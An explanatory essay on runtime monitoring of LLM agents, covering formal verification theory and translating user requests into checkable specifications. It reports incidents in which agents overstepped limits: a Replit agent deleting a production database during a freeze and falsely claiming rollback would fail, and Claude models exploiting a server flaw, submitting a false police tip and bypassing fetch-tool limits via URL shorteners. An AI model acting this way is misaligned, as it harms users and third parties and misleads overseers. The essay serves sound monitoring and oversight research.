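# Can a User's Intent for an AI Agent Be Specified Well Enough to Monitor at Runtime?

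## What a monitor sees and what a user wants

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, operates other software to carry out a user's request. The user writes the request in ordinary language, and the model searches the web, edits files, sends email or makes purchases through connections called tools. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, developers may add a runtime monitor, a second program that checks the agent's actions as it works.

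A monitor needs a standard to check against. Runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks systems as they run, took its name from a 2001 workshop and has since developed a detailed theory of what monitoring can establish. The theory starts from a precise written statement of correct behaviour. An agent's user has usually typed a sentence or two, and it is an open question how much of what they meant can be stated that precisely.

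### The agent loop

A run begins when the software around the model sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a proposed call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as the file-deletion tool and the path of a folder. The software executes the call and adds the tool's output, such as a confirmation or an error message, to the text that the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the software ends the run.

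The model only produces text, and another program turns that text into actions such as deleting a folder or sending an email. A monitor placed between the two is a gate, which can hold a proposed action before the tool carries it out. A monitor can also read each step as it happens and raise an alarm without holding anything, or review the whole record after the run ends. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used both a gate and review after the run. One classifier looks for attempts to escape a testing environment or obtain unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Separately, Anthropic ran automated monitors over the transcripts of finished evaluations. Review after the run can draw on the complete record, including all tool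 outputs, but it comes too late to prevent anything.

### Two incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to production systems. Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before implementing them (SFist, 2025).

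The rules were clear enough, but they existed only as text in the prompt. Such text influences what the model is likely to produce, but no part of the system compared the proposed command with the prohibition before running it. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026), a proposal for checking an agent's actions against the user's instruction, makes this its main point about the case. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, so the paper overstates the loss when it calls it irreversible. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, which shows that, for monitoring, an agent's own account of a run is a poor substitute for a record of the calls and the tools' replies.

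Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with an automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases protects production data whatever the user has asked for, but it doesn't help a user whose rule is about something else.

The second case is a group of incidents that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) sorts into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

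*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB, gives more detail on the forms. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled out a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic classes most of the behaviours it reported as "persistence", in which Claude finds that it cannot do the task within the limits set for it and gets around a limit when it should stop.

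A Korean-language summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), relays Anthropic's view that clearly stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries might have prevented some of these failures. According to the summary, Anthropic also cautions that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so it combines several defences, including alignment training and classifiers. Lemkin had stated his rules, but nothing enforced them. The fetch tool's limits were enforced, yet a shortened web address got past them, which shows that a working check may not cover everything it was meant to prevent.

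### Events, traces and verdicts

In runtime verification, an event is one recorded step of a run, such as a tool call with its arguments or the tool's reply. The sequence of events in one run is a trace, and the part seen so far is a prefix. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), defines an event more simply, as the set of basic facts that hold at one step. Under that definition, a monitor receives only which facts from a list fixed in advance are true at each step and which are false, not a description such as "the agent emailed the landlord about the leak".

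A property is the set of traces that count as acceptable. For example, the property "never delete a file" is the set of all traces that contain no file deletions. A specification is a written, checkable statement of a property. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026), an essay on applying programming-language research methods to agents, collects examples from current work, including one that requires an agent to authenticate a customer before retrieving that customer's order.

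A formal monitor is a program that reads a trace event by event and gives the verdict that a formal specification implies. Bollig builds such monitors as Moore machines. A Moore machine has a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that fixes the next state from the current state and the incoming event, and an output attached to each state. For the authentication rule and a single customer, three states are enough:

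| State | What has happened so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Neither authentication nor retrieval | Undecided |
| Cleared | Authentication came first | True |
| Violated | Retrieval came first | False |

The machine starts in the "waiting" state, and irrelevant events leave it there. An authentication moves it to "cleared", a retrieval moves it to "violated", and it never leaves either of those states. A real deployment would run one copy of the machine for each customer.

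A monitor needs the third verdict, "undecided", because it has to judge a trace from a finite prefix. Bollig's traces are typically infinite, because the theory deals with systems that keep running. An agent's run does end, but until then its monitor also has only a prefix. The theory's best-known classes of property, safety and liveness, differ in what a finite prefix can settle. In this field, a property has "monitorability" if, after every prefix, some finite continuation would settle the verdict. In AI safety, the same word refers to an unrelated question, whether an overseer can understand a model's written reasoning.

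A monitor may also miss part of what happens at each step. In one of Bollig's examples, the observer can see the facts *p* and *r* but not *e*, which marks an error. A run with an error alongside *p* at the second step therefore looks the same as a run without the error. Barke and Murali describe the same problem in an agent. In their example, the system records only when the agent reads or sends an email, and the specification requires a response to every message from a certain sender. If the agent reads such a message, leaks a password and then responds, it satisfies the specification and the monitor reports nothing wrong. As a partial remedy, they suggest that designers forbid every action they have not explicitly allowed. The leak would then violate the specification, but the monitor could catch it only if the system recognised it as a separate action.

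An LLM judge is a language model that receives an action or a trace, usually as text, and decides whether it is acceptable. It needs no fixed list of facts or formal specification, so a developer can ask it directly whether an email was rude. But the model can be wrong, whereas a formal monitor's verdict follows from the specification and the recorded events. The two can also be combined. Barke and Murali give the example of a cooking agent with a rule about rotten food. The rule can be a logical formula, while a fallible model decides whether a given item counts as rotten. If the model misjudges the item, the verdict can be wrong even though the logic is correct.

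### Intent, request and specification

The user's intent is what the user wants from the task, stated or not. It has two parts, and Batole and colleagues define it accordingly as a pair (*G*, *C*). *G* is a goal, a description of the desired end state. *C* is a set of constraints that must hold throughout. If a plan π starts from state *s*₀ and passes through the states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it is correct when two conditions hold:

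- *G*(π(*s*₀)): the state in which the plan ends satisfies the goal.
- *c*(*s*ᵢ) for every constraint *c* in *C* and every step *i*: no state along the way breaks a constraint.

An agent that does nothing keeps every prohibition but never reaches the goal. Another may reach the goal but break a constraint on the way, and repairing the damage later does not undo the violation. Lemkin got the data back, for example, but the deletion had still violated the freeze.

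Batole and colleagues obtain (*G*, *C*) by translating the user's instruction, and they define a correct plan as one that satisfies the translation. If the translation is poor or the instruction left something out, a plan can be correct in their sense and still be something the user never wanted. It therefore helps to distinguish the intent, which is in the user's head, from the request, which is the words the user typed, and the specification, which is what a formal monitor enforces.

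A request can leave out part of the user's intent because people do not write down what seems obvious. Batole and colleagues use the instruction "clean up my disk", which specifies neither what cleaning up means nor which actions are out of bounds. A user who types it may care a great deal about a folder of family photographs and never think to mention it. Similarly, in the Philadelphia case, a false tip to the police about a murder is plainly unwanted even if the instruction to perform example tasks on random webpages does not mention the police.

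Turning the request into a specification can lose more, as the reports on Replit illustrate. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) describes Lemkin's instruction as a ban on changing any code without permission. Fortune describes a freeze on code and actions, and Batole and colleagues describe a ban on deleting without permission. These versions specify three different properties, though they are nearly interchangeable as summaries for a reader. A command that deletes a database table breaks the freeze and the ban on deletion, but on a literal reading it changes no code, so a monitor built from The Register's wording could have allowed it. An unapproved edit to one line of a program breaks the ban on code changes but deletes nothing of consequence. Lemkin presumably wanted protection against both, and whoever writes the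 specification has to notice that.

### A request to book a trip

A single request can contain demands of very different kinds. Suppose that a user sends an agent this message:

> Book me the cheapest train or flight to Chicago that arrives before noon on Tuesday. Ask me before you pay. Don't let anyone learn why I'm going. Nothing awful.

It has five parts:

- a completed booking, which is the thing the user wants to have at the end;
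- a condition on price and arrival time, which decides which bookings will do;
- an order of steps, with the question to the user before the payment;
- a secret, the reason for the trip, which the agent may know from the user's calendar or email;
- a matter of taste, in the two words "nothing awful".

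## Which properties a finite record can settle

Runtime verification sorts properties by what a finite record can prove about them. In the trip request, the user asks the agent to make a booking and forbids it to pay without asking. If the agent pays without asking, the record up to that payment proves a violation, whatever the agent does next. But while the agent is still working, no record of its calls can prove that it will never make the booking.

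### Good and bad prefixes

In the standard theory a trace is an infinite sequence of events. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, fit runs that stop into the same format by repeating the final state for ever. A property *P* is then a set of infinite traces, and a finite prefix *u* can settle it in either direction:

- *u* is a bad prefix for *P* if no infinite continuation of *u* belongs to *P*.
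- *u* is a good prefix for *P* if every infinite continuation of *u* belongs to *P*.

A longer version of a bad prefix is still bad, and a longer version of a good prefix is still good, so a monitor that reports either never has to take its verdict back. The main classes of property follow from these two definitions:

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a bad prefix.
- *P* is a co-safety property if every trace in *P* has a good prefix.
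- *P* is a liveness property if no finite prefix is bad for *P*, so that every prefix has some continuation in *P*.

"Never delete a file" is a safety property, because any trace that violates it contains a deletion, and the prefix ending with that deletion is bad. "The trip is eventually booked" is a co-safety property, because the prefix ending with the booking is good. It is also a liveness property, because a booking can follow any prefix that lacks one.

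The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness informally in 1977. Safety requires that a "bad thing" never happens, and liveness requires that a "good thing" eventually does. Alpern and Schneider point out that the bad thing must happen at an identifiable point in the run, while the good thing can be spread over the whole run, as when a process has to make progress infinitely often.

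### The safety part and the liveness part

Many properties belong to neither class. "Book the trip, and never delete a file" has bad prefixes, so it is not a liveness property. It is not a safety property either, because a run that goes on forever without a booking or a deletion violates it but has no bad prefix. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. They used topology, but the definitions above are enough for a proof. Given *P*, let *S* be the set of all traces that have no bad prefix for *P*. Let *L* be the set of all traces that are in *P* or have a bad prefix for *P*.

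1. The intersection of *S* and *L* is *P*. A trace in both sets has no bad prefix, so it can be in *L* only because it belongs to *P*. Conversely, a trace in *P* has no bad prefix, so it is in both sets.
2. *S* is a safety property. A trace outside *S* has a prefix *u* that is bad for *P*. Every continuation of *u* has that same bad prefix and therefore also lies outside *S*, which makes *u* a bad prefix for *S*.
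3. *L* is a liveness property. If a finite prefix *u* is bad for *P*, all its continuations are in *L*. If it is not bad, some continuation is in *P* and hence in *L*.

The split resembles Batole and colleagues' definition of intent as a goal and constraints. Constraints on how the agent reaches the goal are typically safety properties, and reaching it is typically a liveness property. However, the safety part can forbid nothing. If *P* is a liveness property, no prefix is bad, so *S* contains every trace.

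A careless split can even keep a monitor from detecting violations of a safety property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that, if the system has at least two states, every property, including "never delete a file", is the intersection of two liveness properties. Monitoring those two properties separately would never raise an alarm, even after a deletion, because neither has a bad prefix.

The theorem also covers only properties that each trace satisfies or violates on its own. The instruction "Don't let anyone learn why I'm going" may require comparing two or more traces, which would make it a hyperproperty.

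### Linear temporal logic and the three verdicts

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for writing such properties down. It starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as *pay* for "this event is a payment". It joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators for time:

| Formula | Reading | True at step *i* when |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next φ | φ is true at step *i* + 1 |
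| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true at step *i* or some later step |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true at step *i* and every later step |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step *k* ≥ *i*, and φ is true at every step from *i* up to but not including *k* |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ is true, or φ is true at step *i* and every later step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. The ban on deletion is written □¬*delete*, and the goal of the trip is written ◇*booked*. "Until" requires ψ to happen at some point, and "weak until" does not.

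These definitions need the whole infinite trace, but a monitor has only a prefix. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore keeps the formulas and adds a third truth value. The verdict on a prefix is "violated" if the prefix is bad for the formula, "satisfied" if it is good, and "undecided" otherwise. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) describes the same idea through an imaginary "ghost monitor", which starts with both "true" and "false" as possible outcomes and rules one out when no continuation could lead to it.

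In general, a monitor cannot work out the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the example ◇*a* ∨ ◇¬*a*. Every trace satisfies it, so the right verdict is "satisfied" before the first event, although each half is still undecided. The same problem arises with contradictory instructions. Suppose one rule requires a payment at some point and another forbids all payments. Each rule starts out undecided, but no trace satisfies both. A monitor for the combined formula therefore reports a violation before the agent has done anything, while two separate monitors report nothing until the agent pays.

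Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by assigning to each formula the full sets of traces and prefixes that settle it. The sets for a compound formula can be built from the sets for its parts. They checked all their definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying mathematical proofs.

### Monitorability

For some formulas the verdict is "undecided" after every prefix, so a monitor for them is useless. To identify such cases, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks in 2006 defined a property as monitorable after a prefix *u* if *u* has some finite continuation that is good or bad. Bauer and colleagues turned this into a definition that doesn't depend on a particular prefix. They call a prefix ugly if none of its finite continuations is good or bad, and a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

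All safety properties pass this test. Let *P* be a safety property and *u* any prefix. If every continuation of *u* belongs to *P*, then *u* is already good. Otherwise some continuation lies outside *P* and, by the definition of safety, has a bad prefix. If that bad prefix is longer than *u*, it is the continuation the test requires. Otherwise it lies within *u*, so *u* is already bad. The argument for co-safety properties is the same with "good" and "bad" exchanged.

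"Every invoice is eventually paid" fails the test if runs are infinite. As a formula it is □(*invoice* → ◇*paid*), and Amjad and colleagues treat the same pattern with requests and acknowledgements. Any prefix *u* can be continued with a payment at every step, which satisfies the formula because each invoice then has a payment after it. It can also be continued with a new invoice at every step and no payments, which violates the formula. So *u* is neither good nor bad. Because *u* was arbitrary, the same is true of every finite continuation of *u*, so *u* is ugly and a monitor for this formula would output "undecided" forever.

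The difficulty comes from "every", which covers invoices that have not arrived yet. For one invoice the agent has already received, "this invoice is eventually paid" is a co-safety property, so a monitor can confirm it when the payment appears. Amjad and colleagues give a similar example, in which "at least *n* events of type *a*" is monitorable for each number *n*, but requiring it for all *n* together, which means infinitely many such events, is not.

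"The trip is eventually booked" is a liveness property too, and it is monitorable, because after any prefix a booking would settle it. A monitor can confirm it but, in an infinite run, can never refute it. It would therefore be a mistake to equate liveness with what monitors cannot check. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, argue that a plain yes or no on monitorability is too coarse for this reason. They distinguish properties for which a monitor can report only satisfaction, only violation, both or neither, and their program Monic computes the answer from an LTL formula. Applied to some rules for an agent, the distinction looks like this:

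| Requirement | Formula | Class | Possible final verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never delete a file | □¬*delete* | Safety | Violated |
| Eventually book the trip | ◇*booked* | Co-safety and liveness | Satisfied |
| Do both of these | □¬*delete* ∧ ◇*booked* | None of the three | Violated |
| No payment until confirmation | ¬*pay* W *confirm* | Safety | Violated or satisfied |
| Every invoice is eventually paid | □(*invoice* → ◇*paid*) | Liveness | Neither |

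In the third row, a monitor can report a deletion but not a missing booking. It can never report success, because a deletion might still follow the booking.

### The dispute over definitions

Researchers disagree on what "monitorable" should mean. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) found that published definitions give conflicting answers, even allowing for differences in notation. One of its examples is "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", which has the same form as the third row of the table and many tasks people give agents. This property is monitorable under the definition credited to Pnueli and Zaks, but not under several others, which accept only safety properties or some subset of them.

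Definitions of monitorability differ in how much a monitor must achieve to be worth having. Aceto and colleagues require every monitor to be sound, meaning that its verdicts are never wrong, and rank definitions by what else they require. Under a strict definition, the monitor must either catch every violation, which limits it to safety properties, or confirm every satisfaction, which limits it to co-safety properties. Bauer and colleagues' definition requires only that some verdict remain possible after every prefix. The loosest useful definition requires only that at least one prefix settle whether the property holds.

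Pnueli and Zaks define monitorability for a property together with a prefix, so their definition fits either of the two weaker readings, "for every prefix" or "for some prefix". Later authors have mostly attributed the "every" reading to them. Aceto and colleagues think "some" is closer to the original intent, because Pnueli and Zaks call a property non-monitorable when there is no prefix after which it is monitorable. The two readings give different results for the property "success comes before any failure, or recovery happens infinitely often". It is satisfied if success comes first, but after an initial failure only the infinite part is left, and no later event can settle it.

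There is good reason to prefer the "every" reading for a request with several demands. Amjad and colleagues prove that if finitely many properties are monitorable in Bauer's sense, any combination of them using "and", "or" and "not" is too, so a request made up of finitely many safety and co-safety demands is always monitorable. The "some" reading lacks this guarantee. In their counterexample, one property holds if *b* occurs infinitely often or the second event is an *a*, and another holds if *b* occurs infinitely often or the second event is not an *a*. Each property has a prefix that settles it, but both hold together exactly when *b* occurs infinitely often, which no prefix settles.

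The confusion has also led to errors. Yliès Falcone, Jean-Claude Fernandez and Laurent Mounier claimed that their definitions of monitorability covered exactly the safety properties, the co-safety properties and the union of the two. Aceto and colleagues showed that these definitions also include "success occurs infinitely often", which is neither a safety property nor a co-safety property.

For an agent's monitor, the strict definition of "monitorable" matters most when a violation does damage, because only a safety property guarantees that every violation shows up in some finite record. A developer who knows only that a rule is "monitorable" in a weaker sense can't infer much about how many violations the monitor will catch.

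### "Ask me before you pay", event by event

Writing this part of the trip request as a formula first requires choosing the facts it will use. The user wrote "ask", but an agent could send a question and then pay without waiting for a reply. The user presumably wants the rule "no payment until confirmation", where *confirm* is true when the user approves and *pay* is true when the agent makes a payment.

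The specifier must also choose between the two kinds of "until". The formula ¬*pay* U *confirm* requires the user to confirm at some point, so an agent that finds no suitable train and pays nothing would violate it. The formula ¬*pay* W *confirm* allows that outcome, which fits the request better. During a run, the verdict on both formulas is "violated" if a payment comes first, "satisfied" if a confirmation comes first, and "undecided" until then. The formulas differ only on runs with neither a payment nor a confirmation.

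A monitor can apply such a formula by formula progression, which replaces the formula after each event with what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. Writing φ′ for the result of rewriting φ with the current event, the rules needed here are:

- a fact becomes "true" or "false", depending on the event;
- "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" stay in place while their parts change;
- ○φ becomes φ;
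- □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ;
- φ W ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)).

Let α stand for ¬*pay* W *confirm*. When the agent searches for fares, both *pay* and *confirm* are false, so α becomes false ∨ (true ∧ α), which simplifies back to α. When the user confirms, α becomes true ∨ (true ∧ α), which simplifies to "true", and the monitor outputs "satisfied". If the agent had paid first, α would have become false ∨ (false ∧ α), which simplifies to "false", and the monitor would have output "violated".

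After the confirmation, however, the monitor has nothing left to check. If the agent buys the approved ticket and then adds a seat upgrade that the user never saw, the verdict remains "satisfied". A stricter rule requires a new confirmation for each payment. Let β stand for □(*pay* → ○α), which means that after any payment there must be no further payment until the user confirms again. The full rule is then α ∧ β, where α covers the first payment and β covers the later ones. The table follows both versions through the same five events:

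| Event | One confirmation is enough: what remains | Verdict | Each payment needs its own: what remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | α | Undecided | α ∧ β | Undecided |
| 1. Agent searches for fares | α | Undecided | α ∧ β | Undecided |
| 2. Agent asks the user | α | Undecided | α ∧ β | Undecided |
| 3. User confirms | true | Satisfied | β | Undecided |
| 4. Agent pays for the ticket | true | Satisfied | α ∧ β | Undecided |
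| 5. Agent pays for a seat upgrade | true | Satisfied | false | Violated |

At event 4 the payment triggers the condition inside β, which puts α back in force. At event 5 a payment arrives while α is in force, and the formula becomes "false".

The stricter rule can never reach "satisfied" in an infinite run, since an unapproved payment could always come later. Chen and colleagues suggest using such differences in reachable verdicts to find mistakes in specifications. In their example, a developer adds an unwanted "always" to a formula. Both versions are monitorable, but only the intended one can reach "satisfied", so the developer could find the mistake with a tool that lists the possible verdicts. The same check would help here if a developer wanted to cover every payment but wrote the rule for only one.

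Amjad and colleagues prove that a prefix is good for a formula exactly when progression rewrites the formula into one that holds for every trace, and bad exactly when the rewritten formula holds for none. To reach every verdict on time, a program has to detect when the rewritten formula is always true or impossible. The simple tidying used above does not always do this. For example, ○*a* ∨ ○¬*a* is true of every trace, but a basic simplifier would detect this only after one more event. Complete checks are slower, and in some cases the formula can grow exponentially as it is rewritten.

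Bauer and colleagues instead translate the formula into a finite machine before the run starts. Their example, ¬*spawn* U *init*, says that a program must not start a new thread before it has finished initialising. This rule, the authentication rule and the payment rule with a single confirmation all yield the same three-state machine, under different names. The method produces the smallest possible deterministic monitor, which reports each verdict at the earliest event that settles it. In the worst case the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but monitors for short rules like these are small.

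### Runs that end

An agent's task normally ends, and this changes which properties a monitor can settle. In the version of LTL for completed finite traces, ◇φ is true if φ holds at some step of the trace, and □φ is true if φ holds at every step. If the run is over and the agent has booked nothing, ◇*booked* is false. The two kinds of "until" can also differ in truth value on a completed run. An agent that gives up without asking for confirmation or paying satisfies ¬*pay* W *confirm* but violates ¬*pay* U *confirm*.

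If the software around the agent writes a "done" event at the end of each run, every property of finite traces becomes monitorable, as Aceto and colleagues note. After any prefix, the next event could be "done", which would complete the trace, and a complete trace either belongs to the property or does not. A monitor can therefore reach a verdict at "done" even on "Every invoice is eventually paid", which it could never do for infinite runs.

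This depends on the monitor being able to see when a run ends. If a run may stop without notice, the monitor can't distinguish an agent that has crashed from one that is waiting for the user's reply, because neither produces events. Aceto and colleagues show that, in this setting, a monitor that must be right about every trace, finite or infinite, and must never change its verdict can handle only the property that contains all traces and the property that contains none. It has to judge the empty trace correctly, because the run might already be over, and then keep that verdict for every continuation.

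A trace must also not count as "done" until everything the agent started has finished. If an agent schedules a payment for Friday and finishes its task on Tuesday, a monitor that closes the trace on Tuesday will miss the payment.

Before "done" arrives, a monitor can still report what the verdict would be if the run stopped now. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split "undecided" into "possibly satisfied" and "possibly violated" for this purpose. While an invoice is unpaid, the verdict is "possibly violated". Once the agent pays it, the verdict becomes "possibly satisfied" until the next invoice comes in. Amjad and colleagues object that such provisional verdicts can be arbitrary. They consider a light that alternates between on and off and is required to be on infinitely often. The light meets the requirement, but the provisional verdict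 flips every time the light switches, so it depends only on when someone checks.

The objection is weaker for an agent's task, because the verdict matters when the agent tries to finish. A provisional "possibly violated" at that point can mean that the agent has not yet done something the specification requires, and a gate could hold the "done" event until the agent deals with it. The same verdict would be useless as a mid-run alarm, because every booking task would trigger it from the first event until the booking.

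### Deadlines

If a property has a deadline, a monitor can reach a verdict without waiting for the run to end. "Booked within three events" is the formula *booked* ∨ ○*booked* ∨ ○○*booked*. Three events without a booking form a bad prefix, and a booking within the first three events completes a good one. The property is therefore both safety and co-safety, and the monitor reaches a verdict on every run by the third event. Amjad and colleagues prove that, for infinite traces, a property belongs to both classes exactly when every trace gets a verdict after finitely many events.

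The same change lets a monitor detect violations of the invoice rule. Henzinger and colleagues describe a system in which requests, grants and clock ticks are all events. The requirement that every request eventually be granted is a liveness property, but a monitor can reject the claim that no request waits longer than *v* ticks as soon as an unanswered request has waited more than *v*. "Every invoice is paid within 30 days" is therefore a safety property, even in a run that never ends. The trace must include clock ticks, though. A monitor that reads only tool calls and replies receives no events while an agent is idle, so it could not report a missed deadline until the agent acted again.

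A deadline is also a stricter requirement than "eventually." If the user never set one and a developer picks an hour, a good booking after 61 minutes causes a false alarm. In the trip request, the train's departure is an outer limit, since a ticket is worthless afterward, but it may be days away, and waiting until then to raise an alarm would leave the user little time to arrange something else.

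### Verdicts and harm

If a monitor can see when a task ends, its complete trace settles every property, and the practical question is whether the verdict comes before the harm. For the payment rule, the shortest bad prefix ends with the payment itself, so a monitor that reads only completed calls detects every violation, but only after the money has gone. A gate can check the same formula with the proposed payment as the next event and reach a verdict before the tool runs.

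A missing booking is different, because the user can still book a ticket after a verdict at "done", perhaps at a higher fare. A developer can write the price condition either as a condition on the final result or as a safety property. As a condition on the final result, "the booked trip is the cheapest that arrives before noon" may be decided only at the end, when the agent has already bought the wrong ticket. As a safety property, it could forbid paying for any trip when the record already shows a cheaper one that also arrives in time. The two versions are not equivalent, because an agent that stops searching too early could satisfy the second and still miss the cheapest trip. But a violation of the second can be detected at the payment, where a gate can act on it.

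A monitor can also reach a verdict sooner if it has a model of the system it watches. The definitions of good and bad prefixes cover every conceivable continuation, including ones the system could never produce. Bollig describes monitors that use a model to exclude those continuations. In one example, a system repeats the event *p* for a while, then produces exactly one *r* or one error, and afterwards produces only *p*. The property is that no error ever occurs. A monitor with only the formula could never reach a verdict on a run without an error, but one that also has the model can report "satisfied" as soon as *r* occurs.

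Likewise, once the last suitable train had left on Tuesday morning, a monitor with access to the timetable could report that the trip request had failed, even if the agent was still searching. That report would be a false alarm if the timetable was out of date and the railway had added a later train that still arrived before noon.

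## Translating a request into a formal specification

A formal monitor enforces the formula it receives, so a mistake in the formula leads to mistaken verdicts. Turning "Ask me before you pay" into a formula means choosing which facts to track, which kind of "until" to use and how many confirmations to require. Few users could make those choices in logical notation, and an agent may get a new request every few minutes, so researchers have tried using language models to do the translation.

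### Sound and complete translations

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a correct translation as one in which the specification permits exactly the behaviours the user intends. Such a specification is sound, meaning that everything it permits is intended, and complete, meaning that it permits everything intended.

In one of their examples, a program must find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is none. An LLM wrote a specification that accepts −1 for every list. This specification is complete because it permits every right answer, but it is unsound because it also permits wrong ones, such as −1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, where the right answer is position 1 (counting from 0). A specification that always requires such a position is sound but incomplete,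 because it rejects −1 for lists that never decrease.

In a runtime monitor, an unsound specification lets violations through and an incomplete one causes false alarms. Suppose the user wants to confirm each payment separately, and doesn't mind if the agent finds no suitable trip and stops. Let β again stand for □(*pay* → ○(¬*pay* W *confirm*)), the rule that requires a new confirmation after each payment. Four candidate translations then compare as follows:

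| Specification | Agent buys an upgrade without asking | Agent finds no trip and neither asks nor pays | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬*pay* W *confirm* | Permits | Permits | No | Yes |
| (¬*pay* U *confirm*) ∧ β | Forbids | Forbids | Yes | No |
| ¬*pay* U *confirm* | Permits | Forbids | No | No |
| (¬*pay* W *confirm*) ∧ β | Forbids | Permits | Yes | Yes |

Soundness and completeness are not useful on their own. The formula "false" is sound for any request because it permits nothing, and "true" is complete for any request because it permits everything.

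*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, while some other authors use the two words the other way round.

### Why no program can check a translation against the intent

A program can often prove that two formulas permit the same behaviours, but a user's intent is not a formula. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) models the intent of someone who wants a program as the set of all programs that person would accept. Software cannot test whether a program belongs to this set, and there may be no algorithm that could, even in principle.

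The obstacle remains even when the intended set is simple. Lahiri gives the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another may want every repeated number removed, leaving 1, 3, 4. If both send the same words, a program that checks a candidate specification against those words receives the same input for both users, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. A more capable program would do no better, because the input doesn't contain the information it needs. The program could ask the user, but then the user is doing the checking, and only for the cases the program asks about.

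Councilman and colleagues expect that a good translation of a typical request will tend to be too permissive. For example, the request "Create a file at /some/path" leaves out the file's contents and owner, so a specification faithful to those words permits files the user would reject. A specification can therefore be unsound because it lacks constraints the user never stated, even if the translator read the request correctly.

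Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, describes a research programme called intent formalization, which aims to translate informal intent automatically into specifications that a program can check. These range from single tests, through conditions on a function's output, to complete descriptions from which software can generate correct code. A developer can start with a test for the most ambiguous part of a request and add more where a failure would be serious. Lahiri considers validating specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is right.

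Most of the evidence for the programme comes from code. In one experiment Lahiri reports, output conditions written by LLMs caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. A developer can reuse a function's specification for as long as the function exists, so checking it is worth some effort. A specification for a single agent request may be useful for only a few minutes, so a method that takes much of the user's time is harder to justify.

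### RefineAct: from a request to a plan

RefineAct, the system that Batole and colleagues propose, builds a specification from each request and checks the agent's calls against it. An LLM writes the specification in Prolog, a programming language based on logical facts and rules, and a Prolog interpreter answers queries about it during the run.

In the first stage, the LLM condenses the request into one goal with a name, a list of parameters and a list of constraint labels. For "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000", the name is *transfer_money*, the parameters are the recipient, the amount and the threshold, and the only label is *balance_check*. The interpreter checks the output for syntax errors, variables that occur only once and multiple goals. If it finds a problem, the LLM gets the error message and tries again, up to three times.

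In the second stage, another LLM call turns the goal into a plan that uses the agent's actual tools. Each step has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which should hold after it:

| Step | Call | Precondition | Postcondition | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check the balance | None | Balance known | None |
| 2 | Transfer $500 to Alice | Balance known | Transfer complete | User confirms the details |

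The design borrows from refinement calculus, a method for deriving a program from a specification in steps that each preserve correctness. One rule splits a goal into two parts, the first of which must establish the condition that the second needs. Another rule replaces a part with a tool if the tool guarantees the part's postcondition whenever its precondition holds. Batole and colleagues describe the resulting plans as correct by construction. But in RefineAct the LLM supplies the conditions, and the interpreter checks only their syntax at this stage.

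The paper's example shows what such a check can miss. The plan is valid Prolog, but it is an unsound translation of the original sentence. The goal from the first stage includes the $1000 threshold, while step 2 of the plan requires only that the balance be known. An agent that finds $600 in the account has therefore met the precondition, and the only remaining safeguard is the request for confirmation.

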